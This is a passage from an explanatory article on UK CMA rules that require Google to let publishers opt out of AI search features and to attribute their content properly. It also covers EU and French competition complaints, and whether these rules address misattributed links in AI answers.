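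Google may not penalise publishers who opt out, for instance by ranking them lower in the rest of Search, according to the CMA's short guide to the rules, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). It must also let publishers opt out individual directories and pages. The deadline was 3 December 2026, with three more months for the page-level control. Google told the CMA that this control was feasible but that it needed the full nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*. The rules also require Google to provide click data, which it added to Search Console two days before the main deadline.

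The rules on attribution are the most relevant to the problem Oumi found. The CMA says Google must properly attribute publishers' content in its AI results. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* describes this as a duty to show clear attribution and an easily visible link whenever a publisher's content appears in an AI-generated result.

On that description, the duty mainly addresses missing credit. If Gemini takes the year 1891 from the newspaper, Google must credit the newspaper. Misattribution is the reverse case, in which Google visibly links to the tourist office but the year did not come from its content. How the CMA applies the rule will determine whether such a link counts as improper attribution. If the CMA decided that a link must lead to the content it credits, the rule would do more than any of the opt-outs to ensure that links support the answers.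 Google would then have to test its links against the text, as Oumi did.

#### The European Commission's case

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into how Google uses publishers' content for AI, under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. The Independent Publishers Alliance had complained to the Commission and the CMA that June. PPC Land's timeline, which runs to August 2026, includes no decision. In France, an alliance of news publishers complained about Google to the national competition authority on 11 August 2026, twenty days after AI Overviews launched there.

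Competition law is suited to questions of bargaining power, such as whether publishers can refuse to supply content without losing their place in search, and whether Google should pay them. A decision against Google could therefore make it easier for publishers to withhold their content or give them a reason to keep supplying it. The linked pages would support Google's answers more often only if the Commission also imposed conditions on how Google attributes the content it uses.
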